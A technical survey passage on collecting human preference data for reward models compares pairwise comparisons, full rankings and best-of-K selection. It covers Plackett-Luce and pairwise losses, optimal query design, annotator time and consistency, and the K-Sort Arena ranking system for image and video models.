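The contractors could also mark ties, which the instructions encouraged when two responses seemed similar in quality. The researchers dropped the tied pairs before training. Under Davidson's model of ties, this does not bias the scores, because the ratio of wins between two responses stays the same, but it discards the evidence that they were close.

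### Formats in use now

Two recent papers describe comparing two responses as the normal way to collect preferences. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) calls it typical to sample two responses and ask people which is better. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also describes pairs as the standard input, and mentions rating a single response as an alternative. Neither paper surveyed AI companies, so they show what researchers consider standard but don't establish what every developer does.

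Some projects also ask annotators how strong their preference is. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. They could say that either answer was much better or slightly better, or that the two were about the same. A ranking doesn't show whether first and second place are almost equal or far apart.

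Pairs also suit the training methods. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses, usually in pairs, without a separate reward model. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* suggests that pairs are also popular because people may struggle to rank several items that differ only slightly.

### Training on pairs or on whole rankings

A reward model gives response y to prompt x a score r(x, y). During training, a program adjusts the model to reduce a *loss*, a number that is high when the scores make the annotators' answers look unlikely. If an annotator ranks the responses $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_K$ from best to worst, the pairwise loss is

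$$L_{\text{pairs}}=-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j<k}\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_j)-r(x,y_k))}},$$

and the Plackett-Luce loss is

$$L_{\text{PL}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\ln\frac{e^{r(x,y_j)}}{e^{r(x,y_j)}+\dots+e^{r(x,y_K)}} .$$

For a selection query, the learner uses only the first term of the second formula. If the model's scores correspond to weights of 4, 2 and 1, the Plackett-Luce loss is 0.97 when the annotator gives the expected order and 3.04 for the reverse order.

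*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two losses mathematically. It assumes that annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. Under these assumptions, estimates from both losses approach the correct weights as the number of rankings grows. With enough data, the Plackett-Luce loss gives more precise estimates, because the pairwise loss treats pairs from the same ranking as independent.

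In their simulations with sets of four and nine, the Plackett-Luce loss gave smaller errors, especially with nine. This agrees with the earlier calculation for nearly equal items, by which breaking a ranking into equally weighted pairs keeps 94% of the information at K = 4 and 88% at K = 9. A project that trains on pairs would therefore need about 7% more rankings of four, or 14% more rankings of nine.

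When data is limited, the proofs by Zhu and colleagues seem to favour pairs. The guaranteed error for the Plackett-Luce loss includes a factor of K² that is absent from the guarantee for pairs. They think the extra factor comes from a loose proof, and their simulations support that view.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* tested the two losses on rankings from an AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which ranked three to five pictures of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to completing a task. The researchers trained one reward model on the full rankings and another on the pairs those rankings implied, then used each to train the robot. The table gives the average success rate over five runs.

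| Task | K | Full rankings | Implied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 3 | 74% | 83% |
| Open a drawer | 4 | 86% | 84% |
| Open a drawer | 5 | 81% | 89% |
| Close a door | 3 | 40% | 44% |
| Close a door | 4 | 48% | 52% |
| Close a door | 5 | 54% | 47% |
| Press a button | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| Press a button | 4 | 41% | 45% |
| Press a button | 5 | 26% | 7% |

The implied pairs did better in six of the nine comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest, for pressing a button with K = 5, had a p-value of 0.045 before correction and 0.405 after. With five runs per method and results that varied widely, the experiment could easily have missed a loss of information as small as 6 to 12%.

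When the AI model compared only two pictures at a time, the success rates were 89%, 39% and 38%, so the extra information in longer rankings gave no clear benefit either. The robot closed the door every time when the simulator supplied the true reward, so longer rankings could have improved the door results much more than they did.

The researchers counted calls to the AI model, and ranking five pictures took one call, the same as comparing two. People need more time to rank five, so this experiment does not measure how much effort rankings take them.

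### Choosing which lists to send to annotators

A project with thousands of prompts can save work by choosing which ones to send to annotators. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each question already has a list of K answers and that the learner must rank every list. Many lists may give the learner nearly the same information. If only one list in a thousand shows how people value a particular feature, a learner that chooses lists at random will rarely pick that list.

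Their method represents answer j to question i by a list of d numbers, $x_{ij}$, and decides what share of the queries, $\pi_i$, each question should get. It chooses the shares that maximise

$$\ln\det\left(\sum_i \pi_i\sum_{j<k}(x_{ij}-x_{ik})(x_{ij}-x_{ik})^{\top}\right).$$

This is a D-optimal design, like the one Thekumparampil and colleagues used to choose sets of items. The determinant is large when the differences between answers point in many directions, so that the rankings show how people value many features. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that maximising it also minimises a measure of the uncertainty about the least certain list, and that no more than d(d + 1)/2 different lists are needed.

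They tested the method on 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, with five answers each. They first estimated people's scores from the rankings in the dataset, then simulated new rankings with the Plackett-Luce model. Their method needed 150 rankings to match the best result the closest competing method reached with 500. On 2,000 questions with two answers each from a dataset published by Anthropic, it needed 300 comparisons to match the other methods' results after 1,000.

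Choosing the lists well therefore cut the number of queries to less than a third. Based on the earlier comparison values, ranking five nearly equal answers gives 3.4 times as much information as picking the best one. The two savings are similar, but choosing the lists well takes no extra time from annotators.

The method fixes each list's share before annotators give any judgements, so the shares depend only on how different the answers are. A list with an excellent, a mediocre and a terrible answer may get a large share even though the learner could predict the order. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a more adaptive version with pairs and found no benefit.

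They have not yet tried the method on reward models built from large language models. In their experiments, the numbers that represent each answer stayed fixed, but developers often update these numbers while training a reward model. Lists that looked informative at the start might then become less useful as training proceeds.

### When reading takes most of the time

CH-Wang and colleagues timed people comparing long responses. Each annotator read a difficult question, a source document such as a Wikipedia page or research paper, and two responses from a language model. Saying which response was better took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. In the word study, choosing between two words took five seconds.

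They don't report how the 419 seconds divide between reading and deciding. Suppose the question and document take 120 seconds to read, each response takes 140 seconds and the decision takes 19. Picking the best of four responses would then take about 700 seconds. If putting them in order adds a minute, ranking all four would take about 760 seconds, only 9% longer.

As with the shorter texts, this depends on how well annotators remember what they read. Rereading all four responses once would raise the ranking time to 1,320 seconds, but annotators who rely on memory instead may make more errors.

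The next table shows how much information each query would provide per hour, measured in separate pairwise comparisons. It assumes nearly equal responses and Gumbel errors. The last column also assumes that errors are 20% larger in rankings than in the other queries.

| Query | Time | Worth per hour | With larger ranking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 419 s | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Best of four | 700 s | 7.7 | 7.7 |
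| Ranking of four, no rereading | 760 s | 18.2 | 12.6 |
| Ranking of four, all reread once | 1,320 s | 10.5 | 7.3 |

Ranking provides more than twice as much information per hour as comparing pairs or picking the best of four, if annotators remember what they read. Its advantage shrinks if they either reread the texts or make somewhat larger errors, and disappears if they do both. Picking the best of four is slightly worse than comparing pairs, because the annotator reads two more responses but provides only half a comparison's worth of extra information.

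The shared document also favours larger sets, since the annotator reads it once for all four responses. With a one-line question and no document, comparing one pair would take about 300 seconds, or 12 comparisons per hour. Ranking four responses would provide 21.6 comparisons per hour if the annotator did not reread and 11.5 if they did.

Limited memory also restricts how many items annotators can usefully compare at once. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues consider only short rankings, citing Saaty and Ozdemir's recommendation to ask people about no more than seven options. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine responses, but they had already rated each one and could use those ratings to recall their earlier judgements.

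If reading takes most of the time, asking another question about the same texts adds little, and that question doesn't have to ask for a ranking. CH-Wang and colleagues also had people mark the passages they liked or disliked in both responses and give reasons. This raised the time per pair by only 9%, from 419 to 455 seconds.

A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite was paired with the version before it as the preferred response. Together with the original comparison, this produced about 10.4 training pairs per item. The researchers calculate that their method is more than nine times faster per pair, but warn against simply counting pairs.

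Their own results show why. They trained one model on 277 ordinary comparisons, another on 277 rewrite pairs and a third on all 1,303 rewrite pairs. When people compared the models' answers, the models scored 1,465, 1,620 and 1,634 on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Almost all of the improvement came from switching to rewrite pairs, and using almost five times as many of them added very little. However, the margins of error were wide because the scores came from only 263 human comparisons.

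### Ranking image and video models

Ranking may suit images better than long texts, because people can take in several images faster. *K-Sort Arena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors enter a prompt, see the outputs of four anonymous image or video models, and either pick the best or rank all four. The site uses these votes to rank the models. The researchers report that their system reaches a stable ranking 16.3 times faster than Elo, which compares two models at a time.

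The figure comes from a simulation with 50 imaginary models. The researchers knew the correct order, and a program cast the votes. Elo needed 11,692 comparisons to put every model in the right place, while K-Sort Arena needed 716 rankings of four models each. The two systems differ in three ways, which the researchers also tested separately.

The first is how they record a model's ability. Elo keeps a single number for each model. K-Sort Arena keeps a normal distribution with mean μ, its current estimate, and variance σ², its uncertainty. When model 1 beats model 2, the estimate for model 1 changes to

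$$\mu_1+\frac{\sigma_1^2}{c}\cdot\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{c},$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve, and c² adds up the uncertainty about both models and the noise in the votes. The estimate therefore rises most when the system knows little about the winner or did not expect it to win. After a ranking of four, the system adds up such changes for all the implied pairs.

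The second difference is the choice of opponents. Elo as tested here matches models at random, which often wastes a vote on a very strong and a very weak model. K-Sort Arena starts with the model that has had the fewest comparisons, then looks for opponents of similar strength or ones it has rarely met. (The printed formula would favour opponents of very different strength, presumably because a minus sign is missing.)

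The third difference is the number of models in each comparison. The table separates its effect from the other two.

| System | Models compared | Opponents | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 2 | random | 11,692 |
| K-Sort Arena | 2 | chosen | about 1,500 |
| K-Sort Arena | 4 | chosen | 716 |
| K-Sort Arena | 4 | random | over 3,000 |

Bayesian updating and better matchmaking together reduce the number of queries by a factor of about eight, and ranking four models at a time instead of two halves it again. Most of the reported speed-up therefore comes from the updating and matchmaking rather than the ranking format. Going from four models to six brought a smaller gain, and the researchers chose four.

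The number of queries also doesn't measure how long people spend on them. Ranking four outputs 716 times requires looking at 2,864 outputs, nearly as many as the 3,000 in 1,500 comparisons of two. The ranking format saves time only if ranking four takes less than about 2.1 times as long as comparing two. In the word study it took 3.3 times as long, including the labels. The ratio may be lower for images, since response times rose only modestly with the number of images in Canal and colleagues' study of food pictures, but videos have to play before anyone can judge them.

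Li and colleagues compare their two voting formats only by counting clicks. Picking the best of four outputs orders three pairs with one click, while ranking all four orders six pairs with four clicks, so by their count picking is twice as efficient. But viewers must look at all four outputs in either case. By the break-even rule, ranking four nearly equal outputs is more efficient if it takes less than 2.56 times as long as picking the best one.

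The site has also collected over 1,000 votes from professors and graduate students, who received training and written criteria. The researchers used these votes to build public rankings of real models, but the test of speed used only simulated votes.

### When picking the best output is enough

Asking annotators to pick the best output is often enough if the project only needs that one, for example to choose which of four images to publish. It is also often enough if developers train a language model to imitate only the winning responses.

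A reward model also has to recognise bad outputs. During training, a language model produces many responses that are worse than the best one in any annotated set, and the reward model has to score a mediocre response above a harmful one. If annotators almost always pick the same excellent response, their picks give little information about the others.

Suppose an excellent, a mediocre and a harmful response have weights of 100, 10 and 1. In 1,000 selection queries, annotators would pick the excellent response about 901 times, the mediocre one 90 times and the harmful one 9 times. Only the last 99 answers help the learner compare the mediocre response with the harmful one, whereas all 1,000 answers would help if annotators ranked the responses instead. Ranking three responses takes far less than ten times as long as picking one, so ranking is a much better way to learn how the mediocre and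 harmful responses compare.

A best-worst query identifies the worst response as well as the best. But neither this query nor a ranking can show that all the responses are bad, so a project needs separate questions for that, like the ones InstructGPT's contractors answered.

Asking for the lower places in a ranking helps only if the sets include the kinds of bad output that matter. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example in which a learner chooses among four actions but has very little data about some of them. By chance, it may overestimate an action it has rarely seen and choose it. Its expected loss never falls below 0.1, however many comparisons it collects in the same way.

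They avoid the problem with a pessimistic method, which lowers the score of any action in proportion to the learner's uncertainty about it. Ouyang and colleagues used a related safeguard when they trained InstructGPT, a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. A project could also collect new comparisons of the model's outputs during training, so that the annotators see its latest mistakes.

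### How much fine ordering the answers can support

People often change their minds about which response they prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% for pairs where they had originally rated one response much better, and 58.6% for pairs where they had rated one slightly better.

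Random answers would have matched less than half the time, since people could also answer "about the same". But the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, so people would probably be less consistent about random pairs. The sample is also small, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

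These figures give a rough estimate of how reliable a ranking would be. If we ignore ties, someone who repeats 68% of their choices picks their usual favourite about 80% of the time. The figure is 71% for slight preferences and 85% for strong ones. The table applies the last two figures to four responses, with the same gap between each response and the next, and assumes that annotators rank them according to the Plackett-Luce model.

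| Gap between neighbours | Best comes first | Whole order correct | Best ranks above worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 60% | 27% | 93% |
| Strong | 82% | 57% | 99% |

When adjacent responses differ only slightly in quality, almost three quarters of the rankings contain at least one mistake, but only 7% put the worst response above the best. A single ranking is therefore good evidence about which of two responses is better if they are far apart in the ranking, but weak evidence if they are adjacent. Even if an annotator could judge two slightly different responses five times independently, the majority verdict would still be wrong about 15% of the time.

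The fine order can still help train a model that learns from thousands of rankings, because a slight preference provides about a third as much information about a person's usual favourite as a strong one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the strong preferences because they were more consistent. That gives a cleaner test of the reward model, but training on strong preferences alone discards some useful evidence.

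Different people agree with each other about as often as these participants agreed with themselves. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. CH-Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This corresponds to agreement on about 73% of pairs if each response won half the time and annotators could not report ties. InstructGPT's contractors had passed a test that included agreement with the researchers' rankings, so less carefully selected annotators might agree less often.

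Disagreement between people also limits a reward model's measured accuracy. The InstructGPT reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of contractors whose answers it was trained on, and 69.6% of those of other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so these tests can hardly show whether a more detailed ranking would have produced a better model.

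Some inconsistent answers may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often answer a question even if they have no opinion, or form one on the spot. When they removed the least consistent annotators from two datasets of human judgements about AI outputs, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

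Inconsistent annotators may also hold different opinions from consistent ones, so removing them can remove real disagreement along with the noise. These figures concern judgements of individual items, and rankings may be more or less affected. Still, the figures show that errors do not always cancel out, and a ranking requires an annotator without an opinion to fill more places.
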